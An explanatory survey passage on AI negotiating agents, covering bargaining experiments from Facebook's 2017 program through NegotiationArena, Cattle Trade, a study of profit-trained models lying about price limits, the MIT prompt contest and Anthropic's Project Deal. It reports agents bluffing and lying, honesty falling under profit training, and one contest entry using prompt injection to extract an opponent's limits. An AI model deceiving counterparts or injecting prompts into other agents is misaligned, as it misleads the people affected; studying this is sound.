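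At the start of training, the buyer's opening offers were close to its full budget, which showed the seller roughly how much it could pay. Over the first 12 rounds, its opening offers fell steeply and it captured more of the gain. Between rounds 12 and 20, the offers became so low that sellers refused them and negotiations ended in deadlock. The buyer then learned to make concessions and argue for its prices, and its earnings rose again through round 60. By the end, it captured more of the gain than models over ten times its size, and it still did well against stronger sellers and sellers instructed to be hostile.

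Bergemann and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also make a model concede more. They first trained two smaller Qwen models to imitate example negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but lowered their deal rate, because they had learned to hold out. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then raised the deal rate again and reversed part of the increase in share. The researchers attribute this to their reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

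The two results are compatible. Liu's buyer gave in easily at first and Bergemann's models held out, but in each case training moved them towards whatever was rewarded against one particular opponent, which was not learning itself. Neither experiment tested what happens when sellers are also trained for profit. Both sides might then open with extreme offers, and the deadlock that Liu's buyer passed through in eight rounds of training could last longer.

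Liu's buyer recovered from the deadlock partly through the arguments it made. Its reward depended on the price, the two sides' limits and the format of its messages, so an argument that lowered the price earned the same reward whether or not it was true.

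## Bluffing and false claims by bargaining agents

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained an earlier bargaining program that, like Liu's buyer, was rewarded for results regardless of honesty. It learned to mislead people about its preferences.

### Four books, two hats and a ball

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, had programs and people use written chat to divide a set of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each side had its own private values for the items, which totalled 10 points for the full set. If they failed to agree, both sides got zero.

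The program first learned to imitate 5,808 chats between people, which made it fluent, but it compromised too readily. It then practised against a fixed copy of itself, using reinforcement learning to raise its score. Finally, the researchers had it plan each message by writing ten candidates, simulating five ways the rest of the chat might go after each one, and sending the candidate with the best average score.

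Nobody designed the program to deceive, and the people it imitated had mostly been honest. But it sometimes showed interest in an item that was worthless to it, and later gave the item up as if this were a compromise. In one chat the values were as follows:

| Item | Number | Value of each to the program | Value of each to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 2 |

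The program offered the person the ball in return for everything else, which would have given the program 10 points and the person 2. The person refused, falsely claiming that the ball was worth nothing to them. The program then asked for just the hats, and the person accepted. The program still got 10 points, and the person got 6.

The new offer tripled the person's score and left the program's unchanged, so it was not a concession as defined here. If the program had asked for only the hats at the start, the person might well have demanded one of them. Splitting the hats evenly and giving the person the books and the ball would have given the program 5 and the person 8. Because the program had also asked for the books, it could give those up instead of a hat. LyingAgent used much the same trick in ANAC's human-agent league, but its designers had programmed it to do so.

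Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this but did not count them or compare chats with and without the feint, so its effect on the program's score is unclear. The program's tactics overall worked much better against software than against people. Against the version that only imitated, it scored 8.3 to 4.2 and reached a deal in 94% of chats. Against people it scored 4.6 to 4.2, and only 57% of chats ended in a deal. People often preferred zero points to giving in to an opponent that kept repeating its demand. The imitation-only version had averaged 4.7 against people, so the extra training and planning did not raise the program's score against them.

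### Pretending to be desperate

By 2024, researchers could make a language model put on an act by asking it to. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which two models play one of three games. In a trading game, each player has plenty of one resource and little of another. In a version of the ultimatum game, the players must agree on how to split one player's $100, or both get nothing. In the last, a seller whose object cost 40 units of play money bargains with a buyer who values it at 60.

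The researchers told one copy of GPT-4 to "fake being desperate" and beg, and paired it with a copy that had no such instruction. Feigning desperation raised its payoffs by about 20%. They told another copy to be cunning and insult its opponent. In the $100 game, this copy got the larger share in 82% of the games that did not end in a tie. But its average payoff was about $49, roughly the same as without the instruction, because the talks broke down more often.

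Feigned desperation is only partly a bluff in the sense used here. One buyer using this tactic wrote that it badly needed the object but had very little money, and asked for a price of 45. The claim to have little money was a bluff about what it could pay, since buyers in that game started with 100 units. The claim to need the object badly was also false, but it should have raised the price, because a desperate buyer will pay more to avoid losing the deal.

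In the $100 game, there was hardly anything to bluff about, because both players knew the amount and knew that they would get nothing if they failed to agree. Begging could help there only if GPT-4 responded to pleas as a sympathetic person would. The 20% therefore mixes the effects of bluffing and begging. It also reflects how GPT-4, which is now several generations old, reacted to an act that the researchers had scripted.

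### Worthless offers in a card game

More recent tests let models decide for themselves when to bluff. Müller and Müller (2026), in *Cattle Trade*, used a card game known in English as *You're Bluffing!* Four players collect sets of four matching animals, and a player's score is the total value of the completed sets multiplied by their number. Players get animals at auctions or by challenging an opponent who owns the same kind of animal. A challenge works like this:

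1. The challenger puts down money cards face down. The opponent can see how many there are but not what they are worth. Each player starts with two cards worth zero, which are in the game for bluffing.
2. The opponent can accept, which means taking the money unseen and handing over the animal.
3. Otherwise the opponent counters with face-down cards of its own. The two players swap their money, and whoever offered more wins the animal.

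A player who offers two zeros for a cow gets it free if the opponent accepts. If the opponent counters with 10 coins, the bluffer loses a cow and keeps the 10 coins. A counter of 200 coins would also win, but the opponent would have paid 200 when 10 would have been enough. So an opponent with money can always call a bluff, but has to decide how much to spend without knowing whether the offer is a bluff.

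An early workshop version of *Cattle Trade* covered six models and 33 games. High offers in trades predicted success, as did frequent use of the auctioneer's right to keep an animal by matching the top bid. Strategies of pure bluffing did badly. The full study has seven models, three simple hand-written programs (in italics below) and 242 games. These are the results from 98 of them:

| Player | Skill rating | Trade offers worth nothing | Points per coin spent |
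|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 8.8% | 1.77 |
| *TrackerAgent* | 28.7 | 27.0% | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 7.0% | 1.46 |
| *SetRaceAgent* | 27.3 | 23.0% | 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 15.7% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 17.0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 15.2% | 0.74 |
| *EconomyAgent* | 22.1 | 30.6% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 15.6% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 25.7% | 0.23 |

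Among the language models, the two best bluffed least and the worst bluffed most. But TrackerAgent came second despite bluffing even more than the worst model, so frequent bluffing alone does not make an agent lose.

Careful spending separated winners from losers much more clearly. The top four players all got at least 1.46 points per coin, and nobody else got more than 0.80. Part of this relationship is built in, because the measure is final score divided by coins spent, and winners have high scores by definition. But there is some independent evidence. The hand-written programs never bid more money than they had, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so most often. It also started trades when it had no money left, so a counter of 10 coins was enough to beat it.

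Gemini 3 Flash timed its bluffs better. It made worthless offers to opponents who had run out of money and offered 500 coins or more to rich ones. An opponent with no money can at best match a worthless offer, and the challenger wins after three ties, so the bluff would work even if the opponent saw through it. The model needed a good estimate of other players' money to do this.

These were cheap models run with little reasoning, and stronger models may bluff better. The players also could not talk, so they could bluff only with cards.

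### Lying about the price of bread

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured whether bargaining agents were honest about their price limits, not about the quality of the goods. Two copies of the same model bargained over a grocery item, such as a loaf of bread, for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

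Each side's reservation value was the price it could get on the open market if the talks failed. In some negotiations, one side knew both reservation values, while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. GPT-5.2 then used the transcript and the true values to score honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 means an outright lie about one's reservation value, 1 means a misleading claim that is technically true, and 2 means keeping quiet about damaging facts. For credulity, 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

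The table shows what happened when the seller was the informed side.

| Model on both sides | Seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Seller's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 41.7% |

The averages don't show what share of sellers lied, since a mixture of 0s and 2s can also average 1. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that outright lies were rare, and that agents mostly misled or withheld information. The scores looked much the same when the buyer was the informed side. When neither side knew the other's limit, most agents were more sceptical, with credulity scores below 2.

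One of the outright lies came from a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could have sold a loaf for $1.32 elsewhere. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, opened at $1.50. The seller replied that this barely covered the flour and the time, and later said it could not go below $2.30. They agreed on $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the gain. Unlike the declaration of Schelling's buyer, the seller's claim about $2.30 was clearly false, because its instructions contained its true limit.

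On average, however, the informed and less honest side did worse. Theory predicts that it should get most of the gain, but it got 28% to 42% in either role. It tended to concede towards the ambitious opening price of the side that knew less. Extra information had not helped the Qwen seller in the car negotiations either. Lying may still have helped, because the study had no comparison group of informed agents that told the truth, and they might have done even worse.

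### Training for profit

The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning rather than testing what happens when an agent's instructions tell it to maximise profit. The model's reward was its share of the available gain, or zero for an impasse.

The study used two versions of the training algorithm, one gentler and one harsher. A buyer trained with either version pushed the price down by about 45% of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. For sellers, the gentler version raised the price by 35% of the gain and lowered honesty by 0.44, while the harsher one raised the price by 47% and lowered honesty by 0.72. The seller trained with the harsher version charged an average price slightly above what the item was worth to the buyer. Its deal rate was also 28 percentage points lower than before training, so its earnings rose less than those of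 the seller trained with the gentler version.

The effect on belief was less consistent. Untrained buyers became noticeably more credulous, by 0.46 points, when they faced the gentler seller but not when they faced the harsher one.

Liu's and Bergemann's experiments had trained only one side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. This training mostly moved prices in the seller's favour rather than towards an even split. In the conditions where one side was better informed, it also led to fewer deals and reduced the total gain by up to 14% of what was available.

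The reward had no term for deception, so the drop in honesty came from pursuing profit alone. However, some of the drop may be due to how GPT-5.2 scored the transcripts. In one negotiation over salt, the untrained seller wrote that it was happy to offer a fair price and asked for $5.50. The trained seller also wrote that it wanted a fair price, but asked for $7.00 from a buyer whose limit was $6.17. The opening messages were almost equally bland, but the untrained seller scored 2 for honesty and the trained seller scored 0. In cases like this, the score may reflect greed as much as false statements.

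### Permission to deceive

Instructions can also openly allow deception. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets for goods such as cameras and drones. In all but the simplest market, the instructions tell both buyer and seller that they can be deceptive or cunning. Agents could lie about quality as well as price, but the results don't include a count of lies.

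One study gives buyers a score of up to 3, based on the price they pay and whether they get the product they wanted. It reports that deception raised buyers' scores by about 0.10 and the share of talks ending in a deal by 10.6 percentage points.

Most of this improvement probably has nothing to do with deception. The plain market offered only one product, while some of the deceptive markets offered several, which makes it easier for both sides to agree on one. In the one-product markets, the five models tested averaged a deal rate of 78.4% without permission to deceive and 78.6% with it. The buyers' average score rose from 1.20 to 1.27, though GPT-4o's fell. Sellers were also allowed to deceive, so even this small average rise doesn't measure what a buyer gains by lying to an honest seller.

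### How checking changes a bluff

In most of these tests, agents could not check what the other side told them. Whether a bluff benefits the bluffer depends heavily on whether the other side can check it.

In the bicycle example, if the student believes the seller's invented offer from the neighbour, the price rises from $170 to $190 and the seller's gain from 50 to 70. Suppose the student might ask to speak to the neighbour. If he finds out that the offer is invented and goes back to bargaining, they still agree on $170, so she loses nothing by lying. But if he walks away from sellers who lie to him, she gets 0 when he checks. With a probability *q* that he checks, her expected gain from lying is 70 × (1 − *q*). This exceeds the 50 she gets by being honest only if *q* is below 2/7, or about 29%.

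Checking saves the student $20 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. If he thinks a third of such claims are false, he should be willing to spend up to about $6.70 on checking. A software agent that can make an enquiry in seconds for a few cents should therefore check far more often than a person would.

Honest sellers benefit from this too. A seller with a real offer can put the student in touch with the neighbour who made it, and get her $190 even if the student is sceptical. Once honest sellers do this routinely, a seller who mentions an offer but won't give any details looks suspicious. But the evidence has to come from a source the seller doesn't control, because a language model can invent a neighbour and just as easily write a fake message from them.

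Outside options are easier to check than tastes. The student can ask the neighbour about an offer but can't look up how fond the seller is of her bicycle. An agent with a search tool could often have looked up the market prices that the grocery sellers used as limits, as well as some of the outside options that o4-mini invented when selling a house. Oh and colleagues list the lack of search tools as a limitation of AgoraBench, since agents could not compare prices or product specifications. In tests without such tools, false claims about outside options may therefore succeed more often than they would in a real market. These tests are a better guide to false claims about private values, such as the Facebook program's apparent interest in books.

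The rules of *Cattle Trade* let a player test any hidden offer by countering it. TrackerAgent countered every hidden offer, so nobody could get an animal from it just by pretending that a worthless offer was worth taking.

### Bluffing with a threat

A bluffed valuation is a false claim about the present or past. If a seller tells a student that a neighbour has made an offer, the student can find out whether that is true before he pays. A bluffed threat is about a future act that the speaker doesn't intend to carry out. If the seller threatens to post a damaging review, the student can check whether she is able to post one and whether she has done so before, but not what she will do if he refuses.

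The buyer can find out whether the seller's threat to post the review is a bluff only by refusing, which is more dangerous than doubting her story about the neighbour. If he is wrong about the neighbour, he loses a bicycle he wanted, but if he is wrong about the review, he also ends up 40 worse off than if he had never met her. Even if the threat was a bluff when she made it, she may decide to post the review after he refuses so that later buyers take her seriously.

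The tests in this section measure bluffs about values, money and outside options. AgoraBench comes closest to testing threats, because its buyers are told that they can leave and can use this in bargaining. One Gemini 1.5 Pro buyer planned to hint that it might walk away "to add pressure". If it did not intend to leave, this was a bluff about its intentions, but leaving would only have returned the seller to the disagreement point. No agent in these tests could do anything worse to its opponent. Diplomacy players, by contrast, can lie about attacks they are able to carry out. A model's willingness to mislead a buyer about the price of bread is therefore weak evidence about whether it would make a false threat or carry out a real one.

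## Warm and dominant agents in the MIT negotiation competition

Most people who send an agent to bargain for them can't retrain its model, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did, but they can instruct it to be charming or ruthless. In February 2025 Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a contest in which people from more than 40 countries wrote such instructions. Warm agents did better on average, mainly because more of their talks ended in a deal, according to results published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants had expected a hard-nosed agent to do best.

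### One model, 197 sets of instructions

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers told the model to forget anything it had learned about negotiation and to take its strategy and manner only from the entrant's text. Because all the agents used the same model, differences in their results came from the entrants' texts or from chance.

In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. The organisers told the entrants how their agents had compared with the others, and 197 people submitted a text for the final. The final had one distributive scenario, the price of a used chair, and two integrative ones, a rental contract and an employment contract, in which each side cared more about some terms than others. Every agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role. The final produced about 116,000 negotiations,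 and the whole contest produced 180,098.

The researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, score each text from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant firmness in pursuing one's own interests, for example by opening with an ambitious price or using an outside option. A text could score high on both. One of the researchers also scored a fifth of the texts by hand, and the two sets of scores agreed well.

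In the chair scenario, the seller could get $40 for the chair from a furniture store and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120, which left an $80 range for a deal. An agent's value claimed was its gain over that outside option, so a seller who got $90 claimed $50, and an impasse counted as zero. In the two contract scenarios, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points from the terms and got 500 if the talks failed. Value created was the two sides' total points.

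The researchers measured satisfaction by having the agents fill in a questionnaire that psychologists use with human negotiators. It covers the outcome, the process, the relationship and fairness. In a separate check, a model read transcripts of negotiations involving people and guessed how those people had answered. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.58 with the real answers, which is clearly better than chance but leaves two thirds of the variation unexplained.

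### More deals, on slightly worse terms

Between 63% and 75% of negotiations ended in a deal, depending on the scenario. Warmer agents reached more deals. The researchers' estimates imply that agents scoring 50 points higher on warmth had a deal rate roughly 10 percentage points higher in the final and 20 points higher in the preliminary round. Dominance made no clear difference to the deal rate.

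The table shows how much more or less agents earned on average when their text scored 50 points higher on one trait and the same on the other. Figures in brackets are small enough to be due to chance.

| Scenario | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6.00 | −$6.00 | (−$1.00) | (+$0.50) |
| Used chair | +$3.00 | (−$1.00) | +$3.00 | +$4.00 |
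| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | (+26 points) | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | (−17 points) | (+10 points) |

Warm agents earned more than cold ones in all four scenarios when impasses are included, but in three of the four they earned less from the deals they made. Dominant agents got better terms for the chair and the employment contract, but this clearly raised their overall earnings only for the chair.

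The two traits explain 1% or less of the variation between individual negotiations. But each agent took part in hundreds of negotiations, so much of the luck averages out. The agents' average scores in the rental scenario had a standard deviation of 208 points, so a difference of 226 points between two agents is large.

Warm agents may not have been as soft as the "deals only" columns suggest. Suppose a stubborn buyer walks away from a cold seller but agrees to a low price with a warm one. That deal lowers the warm seller's average, while the column leaves out the cold seller's failure. The warm seller could therefore look softer even if both sellers got the same price from every buyer who dealt with both.

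Warm agents also created more value and left their counterparts more satisfied, but both measures mostly reflected whether the agents had reached a deal. Agents that agreed on an employment contract nearly always created about 4,300 points between them, typically within 90 points or so, compared with 1,000 after an impasse. After a deal, the counterpart's satisfaction was usually close to 5.7 on a seven-point scale, however good or bad the terms were. Dominant agents created less joint value within a deal, but 50 points of dominance reduced the total by at most about 0.3%.

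### When a lower price earns more

The bicycle sale, with invented figures, shows how the impasse rate can reverse a ranking. Keeping the bicycle is worth $120 to the seller. She can use a warm agent, which sells at $168 to 75% of the students it meets, or a dominant agent, which sells at $180 to 55% of them.

| Agent | Talks ending in a sale | Gain per sale | Average gain, no other buyer | Average gain, neighbour offers $140 |
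|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 75% | $48 | $36 | $41 |
| Dominant | 55% | $60 | $33 | $42 |

The dominant agent gets $12 more than the warm agent for each bicycle it sells, but earns $3 less per student because it loses more sales. It would earn as much per student as the warm agent if it sold to 60% of the students.

In the last column, a neighbour will pay $140 if the student doesn't buy, so an impasse leaves the seller with a gain of $20 instead of nothing. The dominant agent has more impasses, so it benefits more and moves slightly ahead.

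Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal, because that side may stay at the table even if the other treats it badly. If the students had no other way to get a bicycle, the dominant agent might well sell to more than 60% of them.

### Therapists, bullies and careful planners

An entry called The Art of the Deal scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its instructions were to lie, insult its opponents and use ultimatums or threats. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value because so many of its talks failed.

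Some of this agent's failures may reflect GPT-4o-mini's poor judgement as well as its manner. In one published conversation, it was selling the chair and a buyer offered $125, which was $5 more than the store charged for a similar one. The agent held out for $140, even though it told the buyer twice that the store would pay it only $40 for the chair. The buyer eventually left to buy from the store. A competent negotiator would have accepted the $125, however aggressive its manner.

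Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions were to build rapport, listen closely and then use whatever it learned to get the best possible terms. In its published conversation, it opened at $150, asked the buyer friendly questions about the chair, and sold it for $126 plus a small cushion. The buyer would have got a better deal at the store unless the cushion was worth at least $6.

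In the wider results, the researchers found almost no sign that warmth or dominance worked better when the other was present. A text that was high on both got the benefits of both, but there is little reason to think that combining them added anything more. MIT Sloan, however, attributes this agent's success to the combination.

Another entry, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, an attack that the freight broker's pricing formula was safe from. It manipulated the opposing model into disclosing the worst terms it would accept, then held out for those terms. It ranked second for value claimed but in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which counted against it because the overall ranking rewarded both. A principal who cared only about the price of a chair might not mind. The result is also better evidence about GPT-4o-mini's security than about hard bargaining, since the tactic would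 lose its advantage against an agent that did not disclose its limits.

The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared at length before it bargained. Its prompt instructed it to work out and rank its goals, the value of each term, the worst deal it should accept and what the other side probably wanted, and to hide this analysis from its counterpart. It came first for points earned in the contract scenarios, second for its counterparts' satisfaction and third for value created. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that planning software helped some models in their job negotiation. Despite its planning, NegoMate bargained inconsistently when selling a chair. It accepted $100 when the buyer's latest offer was $90, then asked for $110 before they settled on $100.

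### How far the comparison with Axelrod goes

The organisers modelled their contest on the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 and described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In Axelrod's tournaments, computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move.

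Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, and nice programs did well. Vaccaro sees a striking parallel between their success and that of warm agents. Curhan had drawn the same comparison when he presented preliminary findings at a summit of the Program on Negotiation, a consortium of Boston-area universities.

Niceness succeeded in Axelrod's tournaments because the players met repeatedly. Over 200 rounds against Tit for Tat, a program that always defects gets 5 points once and 1 point 199 times, for a total of 204, while one that always cooperates gets 600. In a single round, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. The MIT agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they could not reward a warm counterpart or punish a cold one the next time they met. A warm agent benefited only if its manner kept the other side talking until they reached a deal.

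"Nice" and "warm" also describe different things. Axelrod used "nice" to describe an agent's moves, whereas the warmth score rates the manner specified in a prompt. Therapist 2.0 was very warm and still tried to get every dollar it could.

The incentives also differ from those in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating helps the other player at one's own expense. In the MIT contest, warmer agents earned more, and their counterparts gained even more. In the sale of the used table, 50 extra points of warmth were associated with $6 more for the agent and $13.50 more for its counterpart. If these figures reflect cause and effect, an entrant had a selfish reason to write a warm text even for a one-off sale.

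Yet among the 157 entrants who took part in both rounds, texts became less warm and more dominant on average after the entrants had seen how they compared with others. The researchers suggest that competitive pressure may have caused this. It is unclear where further rounds would have led. Baarslag and colleagues looked for line-ups of ANAC agents that no team would want to leave, but the MIT researchers did not publish a similar analysis. They also assumed in their main estimates that warmth is equally useful against every kind of opponent. HardHeaded's very uneven results in ANAC give some reason to doubt this.

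### Whether newer models would give the same result

GPT-4o-mini is not well suited to testing warmth, which helps mainly by raising the deal rate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it missed almost half of the possible deals, while the twelve newer models reached nearly all of them. When nearly all talks end in a deal, warmth can't add many more, and who earns more depends on the terms. In the MIT competition, dominance sometimes led to better terms, but warmth did not.

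On the other hand, Zhang's counterpart followed formulas and could not take offence. Two recent models might walk away from a bullying agent more readily than from that counterpart. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the MIT contest on newer models, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

A rerun would need several models, because the same instructions may produce different behaviour in each. An instruction to be friendly, for example, might make one model considerate and another only superficially pleasant. Zhu and colleagues found that honesty varied widely between models in their business-school negotiations, with lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and single digits or low double digits for xAI's models.

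Aggression can still be profitable when it leads to frequent refusals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and programs that updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. The probability-based programs captured the most value, even though others often rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models made cautious, conceding proposals and did about as well as the people. In the bicycle example's terms, the probability-based programs were above the break-even point, while The Art of the Deal was below it.

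The MIT results are also correlations, because nobody assigned warmth at random. Entrants who wrote warm texts may have written texts that were better in other ways. The entry called Loser, whose whole text was an instruction to be the worst negotiator possible, scored 0 for both warmth and dominance. As a seller, it demanded $200 for the chair until the buyer left. Such an entry worsens the results for cold agents for reasons unrelated to coldness. A stronger test would rerun the same texts with only the friendly passages added or removed.

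The agents also could not harm one another. The Art of the Deal had instructions to make threats but, like Agent Cena, could do nothing worse than refuse a deal. Buyers could therefore safely leave and buy a chair from the store. If it could have harmed them, some might have paid the $140.

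## Agents trading for people in Project Deal and Project Swap

The chairs and contracts in the MIT competition were imaginary, so an entrant whose agent bargained badly lost only a place in the rankings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had agents trade people's actual belongings. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. In a second experiment, published in September 2026, agents swapped books on behalf of employees in six offices.

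In most laboratory tests, an agent's instructions state exactly what each outcome is worth. When an agent trades for a real person, that person has to explain what they want, and the agent may misunderstand.

### Four markets at once

Sixty-nine employees took part in Project Deal. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. Afterwards, each participant received a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned from sales, minus what it had spent.

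The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. They took turns in random order to list items, make offers and close deals in ordinary English. They couldn't consult the people they represented, and nobody had to approve a deal. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use agents this way outside an experiment.

Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but the employees learned which only after answering a survey about the results of all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

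### A broken bicycle for $38 or $65

A participant called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In one of the all-Opus markets, this agent advertised for any kind of bicycle and said it could spend up to $100. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed repairs for $75. Rowan's agent brought up the repairs and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65.

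When Haiku represented the same seller in a different copy of the market, it sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

In the $65 sale, each side conceded $10 from its opening price. But Rowan's agent had weakened its position before the bargaining started by announcing its budget and saying it badly wanted a bicycle. The agent that bought the ping-pong balls also revealed its budget, offering $3 while telling the seller that its principal had allowed it to spend up to $5. Shah and colleagues had found that model sellers, too, often revealed their minimum price early.

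The $27 gap between the two bicycle sales is about ten times the average effect of the seller's model, and a single pair of sales can't show how much of the gap was luck. For the averages, Anthropic compared the same participants with each model, and the same items across markets. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

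| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

Each price difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price and about an eighth of the $20.05 mean. The differences may partly reflect skill at finding good opportunities rather than at haggling, since the agents chose whom to trade with.

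Two extra deals is a lot, because the average participant took part in only 5.4 in the real market. But extra deals help a principal only if the principal wants them. One agent, for example, bought its principal a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

The price advantage also exists only because some people have weaker agents. The buyer loses whatever an Opus seller gains on the price. If everyone switched to Opus, these gains would cancel out, and participants would benefit only if Opus also found them more or better trades.

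### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants asked for a friendly agent. One said he didn't want to come across as a haggler because the other traders were coworkers. Another told his agent to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

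Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. Anthropic adjusted for this by measuring how much of the range between the asking price and the seller's minimum each agent had captured. This reduced the difference to about $1, which is small enough to be due to chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. Anthropic concluded that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

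These results don't show that toughness is useless. The last column below gives the approximate range of true effects compatible with each result (a 95% confidence interval), calculated from the published *p*-values.

| Outcome | Effect of aggressive instructions | *p* | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sold | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
| Price received as seller, allowing for asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
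| Price paid as buyer | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

The sample was too small to tell whether aggressive instructions helped or hurt. They could have earned a seller as much as having Opus did and saved a buyer more than Opus did, or they could have cost both of them money. Participants also chose whether to give aggressive instructions, whereas Opus was assigned at random, so aggressive participants may have differed from the others in what they owned or wanted.

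The adjustment for asking prices is also questionable. A high opening price is one of the main tools of a tough bargainer, and the most successful model in the Yale tournament opened far from its own limit. The adjustment makes sense if aggressive sellers owned more valuable things, but if they asked more for similar things, it removed the effect of the tactic that the analysis was supposed to measure.

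The instructions also included asking prices. The numbers in a prompt may matter more than the adjectives. This would fit Liang and Xu's experiment, where stated costs of delay had a large effect on how agents split the gains.

Another possibility is that Claude softened the instructions. A model that has learned to be considerate might adopt a hard-nosed tone and still settle as readily as before. Anthropic doubts that the agents were bad at following instructions, and points to Rowan's cowboy, which stayed in character throughout. But talking like a cowboy didn't require the agent to risk losing a sale, as holding out would have.

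Prices alone can't show whether the agents followed the aggressive instructions. One would have to compare their opening offers, concessions and abandoned talks with and without those instructions. If these were the same, the model had softened the instructions. If the agents did bargain harder but earned no more, toughness didn't help in this market, possibly because it offered over 500 items and many other people to trade with.

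Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its own results and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. In the MIT competition, dominant prompts clearly raised overall earnings only in the sale of the chair.

### Swapping books in six offices

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded on an open trading floor to find them a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books so that the researchers could score how well the agents had represented them.

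Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The re-runs produced far more data on instructions than Project Deal had, and they didn't depend on which participants happened to ask for an aggressive agent. Again, the model mattered more than the instructions.

The Swedish journalist Johan Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that 201 employees took part. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much.

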